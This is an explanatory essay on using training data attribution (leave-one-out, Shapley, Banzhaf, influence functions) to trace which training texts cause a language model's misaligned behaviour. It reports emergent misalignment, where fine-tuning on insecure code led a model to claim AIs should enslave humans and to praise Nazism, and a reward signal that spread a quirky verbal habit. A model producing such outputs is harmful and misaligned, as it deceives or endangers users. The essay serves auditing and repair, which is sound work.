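# Which attribution axioms matter when auditing training data for misaligned behaviour

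## What an audit of training data has to establish

Training data attribution assigns each training example, or group of examples, a score for its effect on a model's behaviour. People have used it to clean datasets, trace where a model learned a fact, and work out what data owners should be paid. An audit for misaligned behaviour uses it to find which training texts are responsible when a language model starts, for example, deceiving its users or recommending violence.

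Auditors can score training data in several ways. Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values are based on retraining the model without some of its data, while influence functions estimate a similar effect from a single trained model. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a joint gain or cost among the people who produced it. It is defined by a set of axioms, which are conditions that such a division should meet. How many of these axioms an auditor needs depends on the purpose of the audit.

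### What counts as a training example

Developers train most current language models in stages, and a "training example" is a different kind of object at each stage. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient case because its developers released the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence.

In **pretraining**, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. The natural unit is the document, such as a web page or a scientific paper. But the training software joins documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences of fixed length, so one sequence can contain the end of one document and the start of another.

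**Supervised fine-tuning** teaches the model to respond as an assistant. Each example is a prompt plus a completion to imitate. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model was fine-tuned on about 2.27 million examples, with completions written by other language models. Some prompts appear up to sixteen times with different completions.

In preference training, each example is a prompt with two answers, one chosen and one rejected, and the model learns to favour the chosen one. The Olmo 3 reasoning models were trained on 200,000 such pairs. Ettinger and colleagues found that training their model further to imitate a stronger model's answers made it worse, but training it to prefer such answers over much weaker ones made it better. The same text can therefore help or hurt, depending on the training stage.

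In **reinforcement learning**, the developer supplies a prompt and a way of scoring answers, but no answer to copy. Olmo 3 sampled a group of answers to each of roughly 105,000 prompts. A verifier (a program that checks the result, or another model acting as judge) gave each answer a score, called its reward. Training then made the answers that scored above their group's average more likely. A sampled answer together with its reward is called a rollout.

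An auditor of this last stage can treat either the prompt or the rollout as the training example. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) uses a smaller unit and scores single records of state, action and reward. The model produces its own training data at this stage, so deleting one rollout changes the model slightly, which also changes the rollouts it produces afterwards. For this reason, *RL-IF* (2026) defines the leave-one-out question over the entire training run, whereas earlier methods covered a single round of updates.

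### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced an odd behaviour back to training. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and staff checked it for verbal tics. They found that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. Use of these words rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators noticed that it was concentrated among users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". That personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, so its responses contained, on average, nearly eighty times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

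The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. The investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers sampled during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, favoured answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, so the investigators tracked mentions during training with and without it, and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data then found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. The search also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and frogs, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

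OpenAI attributes the habit to a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned creatures. Creatures then became more common in rollouts, which developers reused as fine-tuning data. A goblin in the fine-tuning data could therefore be a result of the habit as well as a cause of it. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the cause was known, so OpenAI gave it an instruction against mentioning goblins in Codex instead.

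Nearly every step here compared groups: Nerdy responses with the rest, answers containing the words with answers lacking them, and samples with the prompt against samples without it. The search of the fine-tuning data picked out individual examples, but only by their wording. OpenAI reports no score for how much any one example contributed, and no retrained model that differed only in the suspect reward or the suspect examples. The evidence is circumstantial, but it is good and was enough to choose a repair. The investigation was also much easier because the symptom was a searchable word.

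### Putting a number on the behaviour

A keyword search will seldom find the training data behind a harmful behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every response was code with a security flaw and no comment. The fine-tuned model's answers to questions unrelated to code then included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and illegal advice. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment.

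A search of those 6,000 examples for talk of enslaving humans would find nothing, because the responses contained only code. Judging each response by itself is not enough either. When Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class, the model did not become broadly misaligned. In another experiment, they produced broad misalignment with number sequences in which numbers such as 666 and 911 were frequent. An auditor of data like this has to estimate its effects on the model, and must first define those effects precisely.

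The behaviour measure is a number that represents the behaviour being audited. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) use a typical one in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They give a model 44 prompts, collect ten answers to each, and have a second model score every answer from 0 to 9. The measure is the share of answers that score below 3, which count as misaligned. The average score would also work. If the behaviour were mentioning goblins, the measure could be the number of mentions per thousand responses.

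The value function v(S) is the behaviour measure of a model trained only on the subset S of the training data D. So v(D) is the value for the model under audit, and v(∅) is the value for a model that saw none of D. In an audit of fine-tuning, D is usually just the fine-tuning set and the earlier stages stay fixed, so v(∅) is the value for the model before fine-tuning. For the insecure-code model, v(∅) is 0 and v(D) is 0.20, so an attribution has to account for a difference of 20 percentage points.

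Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, and the same data can yield rather different models. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used reinforcement learning to reinforce a nonsense habit in a small model, which was to reply with a made-up token whenever a made-up word appeared in the prompt. Three runs with identical settings apart from the random seed ended with the habit showing on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. It is safer, then, to define v(S) as an average over runs:

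v(S) = E_r[ b(A(S, r)) ]

Here A is the training procedure, r is the random seed, b is the behaviour measure and E_r is the average over seeds. Paulo and colleagues estimate this average by training twelve models on each version of their data.

Even so, precision is hard to achieve. One of their models, fine-tuned on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, gives misaligned answers about 45% of the time. If every example contributed equally, each would account for less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but 440 sampled answers leave a standard error of more than two points (treating the answers as independent). Measuring one example's effect directly is therefore nearly impossible at this scale, so auditors either remove examples in large groups or rely on estimates. Most of them can't afford to retrain from scratch anyway. Ettinger and colleagues put the full training of their 32-billion-parameter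 model at about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million, and a run like that would give only one noisy measurement of v(S).

### Three purposes of an audit

An auditor may want to find which examples caused a behaviour in the training run that took place. Nautiyal's planted habit was known to come from the early rollouts that had received a bonus reward for the made-up token. In a closely matched earlier set-up, retraining without those rollouts cut the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds, while retraining without an equal number of other rollouts had no effect. An attribution method meant for this purpose should put the rollouts that received the bonus at the top of its list.

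A developer repairing a model has to choose what to remove or change in the training data, which is a question about a future training run. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes this question from explaining the existing model, because the examples that most influenced a model need not be the best ones to train on next. A repair can also change examples instead of removing them. While building Olmo 3, before the fine-tuning stage, Ettinger and colleagues tried adding chat data that contained special formatting markers. The model began to emit the markers in its answers, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the grading software could no longer read the answers. The developers kept the content, which was harmless, but replaced the markers with ordinary text, and the score was then 46.02.

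The remaining purpose is to divide responsibility or cost among the suppliers of data. If three firms sold a developer the training data for a model that misbehaved, each will want to know its share of the cost. Most writing on this concerns payment for useful data. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a proposal to pay contributors by Shapley value, and notes that this requires training the model many times. It also notes that a second fiction dataset may be worth less because the training data already includes the first.

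When payment depends on attribution scores, some people gain if the scores change. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) studies a rule that pays equally for each of the highest-scoring examples for a generated text. Its experiments test whether a developer who wants to pay authors less can mislead an independent attributor through ordinary choices in later training, without seeing how the attributor computes the scores. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) proposes a method for image generators and cautions that scores alone don't establish copying or a right to compensation.

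OpenAI's goblin investigation served the first two purposes and did not require the third. A score that is good enough for identifying suspect data might be useless for preparing an invoice, and vice versa. The three purposes may require different properties, so it makes sense to test each axiom against each purpose.

### Who can carry one out

A model's developer is in by far the best position to audit its training data. According to *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), attribution draws on the training data, the training algorithm, the model's configuration, the trained model and enough computing power. A developer with all of these can retrain on chosen subsets to estimate v(S) directly, as far as its budget allows. It can also use gradients to compute scores that describe how each example affects the model's weights,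 and it can run group comparisons like OpenAI's.

An outsider who has the training data and knows the model's general architecture can train a proxy model on the same data and use it to compute attribution scores. Zhang and colleagues found that a proxy from the same architecture family approximates the real model's scores well, even at a different size. A proxy with the wrong architecture failed, even when they trained it to imitate the real model's answers. Without the training data, an outsider has no examples to score. They can still measure how often the model misbehaves, or try to infer whether a particular text was in the training set, but neither gives an attribution.

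Outsiders usually lack the training data for the leading commercial models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access to it as "currently highly limited" and access in general as dependent on the developer's discretion. Definitions of "white-box" access also differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term for access to a model's weights, activations and architecture, and puts training data under a separate heading, "outside-the-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) counts training data as part of white-box access. An auditor who negotiates for "white-box access" could therefore get the weights without the training data that attribution requires.

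Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an imaginary financial assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that built the model can test whether a poisoned fine-tuning set caused the behaviour. The advisory firm that deployed it can examine logs, prompts and retrieved documents, but not the model's training data. A regulator who sees only inputs and outputs has to rely on substitute models and behavioural tests, and can be less confident in the result.

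*Training Data Attribution*, a report researched in June 2024, lists competitive advantage, legal liability and privacy as reasons developers keep training data private. It suggests that a developer might run attribution for outsiders on selected examples without publishing the whole set. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give a detailed summary of their training data, but nobody can compute an example's attribution score from a summary.

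Fully open models are the exception. Olmo 3 comes with its data, code and intermediate checkpoints, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release with checkpoints from every major stage. Anyone with enough computing power can audit such a model on nearly the same terms as its developer. Paulo and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI ran most of their experiments on a version of Olmo 3.

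## Leave-one-out and Shapley scores, worked through on a small example

Suppose an auditor could retrain a model on every subset S of its training data and measure the resulting behaviour, v(S). The auditor would still need a way to combine these measurements into one score per example. The leave-one-out score, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value are three ways to do this. All three measure how much the behaviour changes when an example is added to a set of other examples, but they differ in how much weight they give each set. With only six training examples, a reader can calculate all three by hand.

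### A dataset of six examples

A developer fine-tunes a model on six examples and measures the share of harmful answers in percentage points:

- a1, a2 and a3 are copies of the same piece of dangerous medical advice. Any one of them adds 60 points, and further copies add nothing.
- c and d add 20 points, but only together. For instance, c might describe a fictional chatbot that gives reckless advice, and d might tell the model that it is that chatbot.
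- e is a harmless recipe and has no effect.

Before fine-tuning the model gives no harmful answers, so v(∅) = 0. After fine-tuning on all six examples, v(D) = 60 + 20 = 80. For any subset S,

v(S) = 60 · [S contains at least one of a1, a2, a3] + 20 · [S contains both c and d]

where each square bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false.

These numbers are invented, and real training would be noisier. But the copies illustrate a common problem called redundancy, in which several examples are each enough to produce a behaviour, so removing any one of them doesn't change it. Different completions of a repeated prompt, like those in the Olmo 3 fine-tuning data, can also be redundant.

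### Calculating the three scores

All three scores start from the marginal effect of an example i on a subset S that doesn't contain it:

Δ_i(S) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

The **leave-one-out score** uses a single marginal effect, the one on all the other examples together. With D∖{i} standing for the dataset without example i,

LOO_i = v(D) − v(D∖{i})

Removing a1 leaves two copies in place, so a1 scores 0, as do a2 and a3. Removing c lowers the behaviour from 80 to 60, so c scores 20, as does d. The recipe also scores 0, so the examples that cause most of the harm get the same score as the harmless one.

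For the **Shapley value**, imagine adding the examples one at a time in a random order and crediting each with the change that occurs when it arrives. An example's Shapley value is its average credit over all n! possible orders, where n is the number of examples:

φ_i = (1/n!) · Σ_R Δ_i(P_i(R))

Here R runs over the orders, and P_i(R) is the set of examples that come before i in order R. Six examples can be ordered in 720 ways. In a third of these orders, a1 comes before the other two copies and adds 60 points. In the rest it adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 20. Example c adds 20 points when it comes after d, which happens in half the orders, so its value is 10. The recipe adds nothing in any order, so its value is 0.

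Many orders place the same set of examples before i. Grouping these orders together gives an equivalent formula:

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ D∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n! ] · Δ_i(S)

The fraction is the probability that exactly the examples in S come before i.

The **Banzhaf value**, which began as a measure of voting power, gives every subset of the other examples the same weight:

β_i = (1/2^(n−1)) · Σ_{S ⊆ D∖{i}} Δ_i(S)

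This amounts to flipping a coin for each of the other examples to decide whether to include it. A quarter of these subsets contain neither of the other copies, so a1 scores 60/4 = 15. Half of them contain d, so c scores 10.

| Example | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3 (each) | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| c, d (each) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of all six | 40 | 80 | 65 |

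An example's score depends on the rest of the dataset as well as on its own content. If a1 were the only copy, all three methods would give it 60. Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, point out that adding one data point could in principle require recalculating every other point's Shapley value.

### Semivalues

All three scores belong to a family called semivalues. A semivalue is a weighted average of an example's marginal effects in which the weight depends only on the size of the subset:

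ψ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ D∖{i}} w_|S| · Δ_i(S)

The weights can't be negative, and over all the subsets of D∖{i} they must sum to 1. An equivalent procedure is to draw a size s at random, then draw a random subset of that size from the other examples, and average the marginal effect of i on such subsets. The semivalues differ only in how likely they make each size. For a dataset of six examples, the probabilities are:

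| Number of other examples present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Banzhaf | 1/32 | 5/32 | 10/32 | 10/32 | 5/32 | 1/32 |

*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) describes the same pattern for datasets of any size: the Shapley weights are uniform over subset sizes, the Banzhaf weights form a bell curve around the middle size, and leave-one-out puts all its weight on the largest size. The differences become extreme in a large dataset, such as the 6,000 insecure-code examples in the emergent misalignment experiments. About 99% of the Banzhaf weight would fall on subsets of between 2,900 and 3,100 examples, while the Shapley value would give as much total weight to subsets of ten examples as to subsets of 3,000.

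In the six-example dataset, any semivalue of a copy is 60 times the probability that the other two copies are absent. Any semivalue of c is 20 times the probability that d is present. Putting more weight on small subsets raises the copies' scores, and putting more weight on large subsets raises the scores of c and d, so the choice of weights determines which examples rank highest.

### The four axioms

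Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the payoff that all the players in a cooperative game obtain together. In such a game, any group of players can work together, and v(S) is the total payoff that group S can obtain.

Leave-one-out scores can be useless for this purpose. Suppose four workers can each earn 10 a day using a workshop owner's machine, and nobody can earn anything without it. Together, the owner and workers earn 40 a day. Without the owner they would lose all 40, and without any one worker they would lose 10, so the leave-one-out scores add up to 80, twice what they earn. The Shapley value gives the owner 20 and each worker 5.

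Shapley derived his value from axioms. In terms of training data, where φ_i is now any score for example i, they are:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to the total, so Σ_i φ_i = v(D) − v(∅). The name has nothing to do with computing cost.
- Null player: if Δ_i(S) = 0 for every subset S, then φ_i = 0.
- Symmetry: if Δ_i(S) = Δ_j(S) for every subset S that contains neither i nor j, then φ_i = φ_j.
- Linearity: if a behaviour measure is a weighted sum of two others, so that v = αv₁ + βv₂, then φ_i(v) = αφ_i(v₁) + βφ_i(v₂).

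Shapley's uniqueness theorem states that the average over orders given above is the only score that satisfies all four axioms for every v. Neyman (2001) sets out the theorem with the same formula in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*. Game theorists usually assume that v(∅) = 0, but a model may already misbehave before fine-tuning. In that case, the auditor first subtracts v(∅) from every v(S).

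Some authors count three axioms instead of four. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* presents Shapley's original version, in which efficiency requires the scores of any group T to sum to v(T) if only members of T affect the outcome. In the small dataset, the five examples other than e form such a group, and so do all six examples. Both sets of scores must therefore sum to 80, which leaves 0 for e. This stronger form of efficiency thus implies the null player axiom.

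The small dataset shows how the theorem works. By linearity, an auditor can score the 60-point effect of the copies and the 20-point effect of c and d separately and add the results. For the 60-point effect, c, d and e are null players and score 0. The copies are interchangeable, so by symmetry they score the same. By efficiency their scores sum to 60, so each gets 20. The same steps give c and d 10 each for the 20-point effect, and the recipe gets 0 for both effects. These are the Shapley values, calculated without the formula.

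The general proof is similar. Any v with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of simple games, each worth 1 point if all members of a particular group are present and 0 otherwise. Null player, symmetry and efficiency together require that point to be split equally among the group's members. By linearity, the scores for v are the same weighted sum of these splits, which is the Shapley value.

Without efficiency, the three copies must still score the same as each other, and e must still score 0, but each copy's score no longer has to be 20. It is 15 under Banzhaf and 0 under leave-one-out.

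Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value, like all semivalues, satisfy the other three axioms. Each score is a weighted average of an example's marginal effects, so a null player, whose marginal effects are all zero, scores 0. The weights depend only on subset size, so two examples with the same marginal effects score the same. Marginal effects add up across behaviour measures, so their weighted averages do too. Both methods fail efficiency. In the small dataset, the leave-one-out scores sum to 40 and the Banzhaf values to 65, but the total is 80.

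Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, define semivalues as the scores that satisfy all the Shapley axioms except efficiency. They use a slightly stronger form of the null player axiom, in which an example that adds the same amount to every subset must score that amount. This fixes the scale of the scores, because otherwise twice the Shapley value would also qualify.

### From dividing payoffs to scoring data

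Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied Shapley's theory to training data and called the result data Shapley. They treat each data source as a player, where a source can be a single example or a whole collection. The payoff v(S) is the performance of the model trained on the set of sources S, such as its accuracy on a test set. Jia et al. (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, developed the same idea in parallel. In these papers, a bad example has a low or negative score because it reduces accuracy. In an audit, v measures harm, so the suspect examples are those with high scores.

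Ghorbani and Zou's argument that data Shapley is the only equitable way to value data contains a mistake. They claim that any score satisfying the null player axiom, symmetry and additivity (the part of linearity that concerns sums) must be the Shapley value up to a constant factor, and they reject leave-one-out for not meeting these conditions. But leave-one-out meets all three, and so does the Banzhaf value. The missing condition is efficiency, so an auditor who prefers the Shapley value to another semivalue because of the axioms is relying on efficiency alone.

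Ghorbani and Zou's experiments give a more practical reason to prefer data Shapley. They put wrong labels on 600 of 3,000 messages in a spam dataset, 100 of 1,000 flower photographs and 100 of 1,000 pictures of clothing, and trained a different kind of small model on each dataset. They then inspected the examples from lowest score to highest. In all three cases, the Shapley ranking led them to the wrong labels with the fewest inspections. The leave-one-out ranking worked reasonably well for one model, but for the other two it was about as good as inspecting examples at random. This is good evidence that data Shapley can find bad examples, but only for small models and datasets of up to 3,000 examples.

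They were more cautious about using the scores for payment. They wrote that they were not proposing to pay people exactly according to the Shapley value of their data, partly because it leaves out considerations such as privacy.

### Deleting the highest-scoring examples

A developer who wants to repair the model might delete the examples with the highest scores. In the small dataset, the three copies share the highest Shapley value. If the developer deletes two of them, the model still gives harmful answers 80% of the time, because one copy is enough to keep the rate that high, but deleting all three lowers it to 20%.

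The next table compares the actual effect of several deletions, in percentage points, with the sum of the scores of the deleted examples.

| Deleted | Actual fall | Sum of leave-one-out scores | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| a1, a2 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| a1, a2, a3 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 45 |
| c | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| c, d | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

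Leave-one-out is by definition right when one item is deleted, but it misses the combined effect of the copies and counts the effect of c and d twice. The Shapley values are right for complete groups but not for parts of them. No set of scores could be right on every row, because removing any one copy has no effect, so each copy would have to score 0, but removing all three takes away 60 points.

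Recalculating the scores after each deletion helps with the Shapley or Banzhaf value. Once a1 is gone, the remaining copies each score 30 under both methods, and once a2 is gone, a3 scores 60, so the developer would keep deleting copies until none was left. With leave-one-out, the developer would stop after deleting c, because every remaining example then scores 0, although the model still gives harmful answers 60% of the time.

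The Shapley value can also be a poor guide to deletion outside invented examples. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, scored input features (the columns of a data table) and retrained models without the highest-ranked ones. A ranking does well on this test if removing its top features hurts performance most. The exact Shapley ranking was the best in only one of the four settings where they could compute it. Features are not training examples, but the formula is the same, and in both cases a fair division of a total may not be a good guide to what to delete.

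### One function behind all three scores

The three scores look like separate inventions, but each can be read off the same function. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended v from subsets to probabilities. Instead of being either in or out, each example i is now included with probability x_i, independently of the others. The **multilinear extension** f(x) is the expected value of v under these probabilities:

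f(x) = Σ_{S ⊆ D} [ Π_{j ∈ S} x_j · Π_{j ∉ S} (1 − x_j) ] · v(S)

When every x_j is 0 or 1, f(x) is v of the included examples. If the other probabilities stay fixed, f is a straight line in x_i, so its slope is the value of f when i is always included minus its value when i is always excluded. This difference is the expected marginal effect of i on a random subset of the other examples.

Now give every example the same probability t. The slope becomes

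g_i(t) = Σ_{S ⊆ D∖{i}} t^|S| · (1 − t)^(n−1−|S|) · Δ_i(S)

At t = 1, only S = D∖{i} has nonzero weight, so g_i(1) is the leave-one-out score. At t = 1/2, every subset has the same weight, 1/2^(n−1), so g_i(1/2) is the Banzhaf value, as *Multilinear extensions and the Banzhaf value* (Owen, 1975) shows.

The Shapley value is the average of g_i(t) as t runs from 0 to 1. To see this, integrate the weight of a subset of size s:

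∫₀¹ t^s (1 − t)^(n−1−s) dt = s! (n − 1 − s)! / n!

The right-hand side is the weight in the Shapley formula. So leave-one-out is the gradient of f when all the inclusion probabilities are 1, Banzhaf is the gradient when they are all one half, and Shapley is the average gradient along the diagonal of the cube, where all the probabilities are equal.

For the small dataset, the extension is

f(x) = 60 · [1 − (1 − x_a1)(1 − x_a2)(1 − x_a3)] + 20 · x_c · x_d

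and the slopes along the diagonal are 60(1 − t)² for each copy, 20t for c and d, and 0 for e. At t = 1 these are 0, 20 and 0. At t = 1/2 they are 15, 10 and 0. Their averages over t are 20, 10 and 0, which match the scores in the first table.

Roughly, t is the fraction of the data that the model sees. When t is small, a copy is usually added without the others and has a large effect, while c usually lacks its partner. When t is close to 1, the other copies are nearly always there already. A copy scores higher than c when t is below about 0.57, and lower when t is above that. The model under audit was trained at t = 1, so leave-one-out is the right score for predicting the effect of deleting one example. To find redundant examples, an auditor has to look at smaller values of t.

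According to *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026), each semivalue corresponds to averaging over t with a particular probability distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Putting all the probability at a single point other than one half gives a "weighted" Banzhaf value, and using a beta distribution gives a Beta Shapley score. Only the uniform distribution gives a semivalue that satisfies efficiency.

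The same method works when each copy is unreliable. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) applies Owen's formula to games in which each player succeeds with some probability and one success is enough. Suppose each copy of the medical advice has an independent 50% chance of teaching the model the habit. The slope for a copy is 60 · 0.5 · (1 − 0.5t)², which gives a leave-one-out score of 7.5, a Banzhaf value of about 16.9 and a Shapley value of 17.5. The leave-one-out score is no longer zero because an extra copy now makes the habit more likely. It is still less than half the Shapley value, and the gap grows as copies become more reliable.

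### How many models the auditor must train

Leave-one-out scores for n examples require n + 1 trained models: one on the full data, which the auditor already has, and one without each example. That is seven models for the small dataset and 6,001 for the insecure-code dataset. Averaging over random seeds multiplies the number of models to train.

Exact Shapley and Banzhaf values generally require v(S) for all 2^n subsets of n examples. Six examples have 64 subsets and twenty have more than a million. For 6,000 examples, the number of subsets has 1,807 digits. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that exact computation is infeasible even for moderately large n, and that random sampling has become the standard approach.

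The usual sampling method for the Shapley value follows its definition in terms of orders. In permutation sampling, the auditor:

1. puts the examples in a random order
2. starts with no data and adds the examples one at a time, retraining and measuring the behaviour after each addition
3. credits each example with the change that followed its arrival
4. repeats this with new random orders and averages the credits.

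Suppose the first order is e, c, a2, d, a1, a3. The behaviour starts at 0 and is 0, 0, 60, 80, 80 and 80 after each addition, so a2 gets 60 and d gets 20. If the second order is d, a3, a1, c, e, a2, then a3 gets 60 and c gets 20. Averaged over the two orders, the estimates are 30 for a2 and a3, 10 for c and d, and 0 for a1 and e. They already sum to 80, because the changes along any order add up to the total, but they make a1 look as harmless as the recipe, e.

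Correcting this takes many more orders. A copy scores 60 points in a third of the orders and zero in the rest, so after 100 orders its estimated score still has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If the auditor retrains at every step, those 100 orders take 600 training runs, whereas 64 runs would give the exact answer. Sampling saves training runs only with larger datasets, and even then it needs many of them. With 6,000 examples, 100 orders would take 600,000 runs.

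Ghorbani and Zou reduce the computation by stopping early. As the auditor adds examples in a given order, v(S) usually approaches v(D), and each further example tends to change v(S) less. Once the difference between v(S) and v(D) is smaller than a tolerance based on the noise in the performance measurement, their algorithm gives all the remaining examples in that order zero credit.

This shortcut can miss examples that work only in combination. In the small dataset, with a tolerance of more than 20 points but less than 60, the algorithm would stop as soon as it added the first copy. Examples c and d would then get credit only when both came before all three copies, and their estimated values would drop from 10 to 1. That tolerance is unrealistically large for a behaviour measured in this way, but in a real dataset, a pair of examples that triggers a rare behaviour could easily have an effect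 smaller than the tolerance.

The Banzhaf value can be estimated from fewer trained models. Wang and Jia include each example in a training set with probability one half, train a model, and repeat. The estimated score of example i is the average behaviour of the models trained with i minus the average behaviour of those trained without it. For a1 in the small dataset, these averages over all 64 subsets are 65 and 50, so its Banzhaf value is 15.

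Every model contributes to the estimate for every example, which saves a factor of n compared with sampling separately for each one. Wang and Jia show that on the order of log(n/δ)/ε² models are enough to bring all the scores within an error ε with probability 1 − δ. Even so, for an error of one percentage point, 1/ε² is already 10,000. Wang and Jia also prove that no other semivalue can be estimated by such a simple difference of averages.

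Newer sampling methods get more information from each trained model. Some fit an approximation of v that takes little compute to the results so far, calculate the approximation's scores, and use the sampled models only to correct its errors. Other methods avoid retraining. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these, In-Run Data Shapley, which is calculated from gradients during a single training run.

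Shapley values can still be calculated exactly when the players are a few large groups of data. If three firms supplied all the fine-tuning data for a model that misbehaved, the firms form only eight subsets. The developer already has the model from before fine-tuning and the model trained on everything, so training six more would be enough to divide responsibility among the firms by exact Shapley value. Ghorbani and Zou scored 22 British health centres, treating each centre's patient data as one player, but even 22 players have about 4.2 million subsets.

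## Influence functions and other scores computed from gradients

Estimating a training example's effect from gradients takes less compute than retraining. A gradient lists how fast some quantity changes as each of a model's weights changes. If an auditor knows how a training example changes the weights and how the weights affect the behaviour, they can estimate the example's effect on the behaviour without retraining the model.

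The best-known estimate of this kind is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to modern machine learning.

### Deriving the influence function

The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts the training example z. Training on n examples looks for the weights with the lowest average loss:

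θ̂ = argmin_θ (1/n) Σ_i L(z_i, θ)

Now give one example z a little extra weight, ε:

θ̂(ε) = argmin_θ [ (1/n) Σ_i L(z_i, θ) + ε · L(z, θ) ]

Setting ε = 0 gives the model under audit. Setting ε = −1/n cancels the weight z already had, which gives the model trained without z.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every ε

(1/n) Σ_i ∇L(z_i, θ̂(ε)) + ε · ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and then set ε to 0. The first term becomes H · dθ̂/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves in each direction. The second becomes ∇L(z, θ̂). Solving for the change in the weights gives

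dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Finally, let f(θ) be the behaviour measure of a model with weights θ. By the chain rule, the behaviour changes at the rate

I(z) = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

This is the influence of z. Removing z changes ε from 0 to −1/n, so the leave-one-out score v(D) − v(D∖{z}) is approximately I(z)/n.

Koh and Liang derive a similar formula for editing an example. Replacing z with z′ changes the behaviour by about (I(z′) − I(z))/n. A developer could use this to compare repairs, such as deleting a conversation or rewriting only its formatting, as the Olmo 3 team did.

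The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction around it. Otherwise H may have no inverse. It also assumes that f is differentiable and that removing one example is a small change. Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, which meets these conditions. For the 500 images with the largest scores, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining.

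Language models don't meet the conditions, because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum and many different settings of the weights can fit the data equally well. In such models, influence functions estimate a more local quantity called the proximal Bregman response, which is defined with a penalty for moving far from the trained model.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a toy model has two weights, a for the recklessness of its medical advice and b for the recklessness of its financial advice. The training data consist of eight medical examples, one with recklessness 8 and seven with 0, and two financial examples, one with recklessness 4 and one with 0. The loss on an example is half the squared difference between its recklessness and the weight for its subject.

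Training sets each weight to the average of its examples, so a = 1 and b = 2. Let the behaviour measure be f = a + b, which is 3. Its gradient is (1, 1).

Eight of the ten examples are medical, so the average loss has a curvature of 0.8 in a and 0.2 in b. For the reckless medical example, the loss gradient is 1 − 8 = −7 in a and 0 in b. Its influence is therefore 7/0.8 = 8.75, and dividing by ten gives an estimated leave-one-out score of 0.875. The same calculation for the reckless financial example gives an influence of 2/0.2 = 10 and a score of 1.

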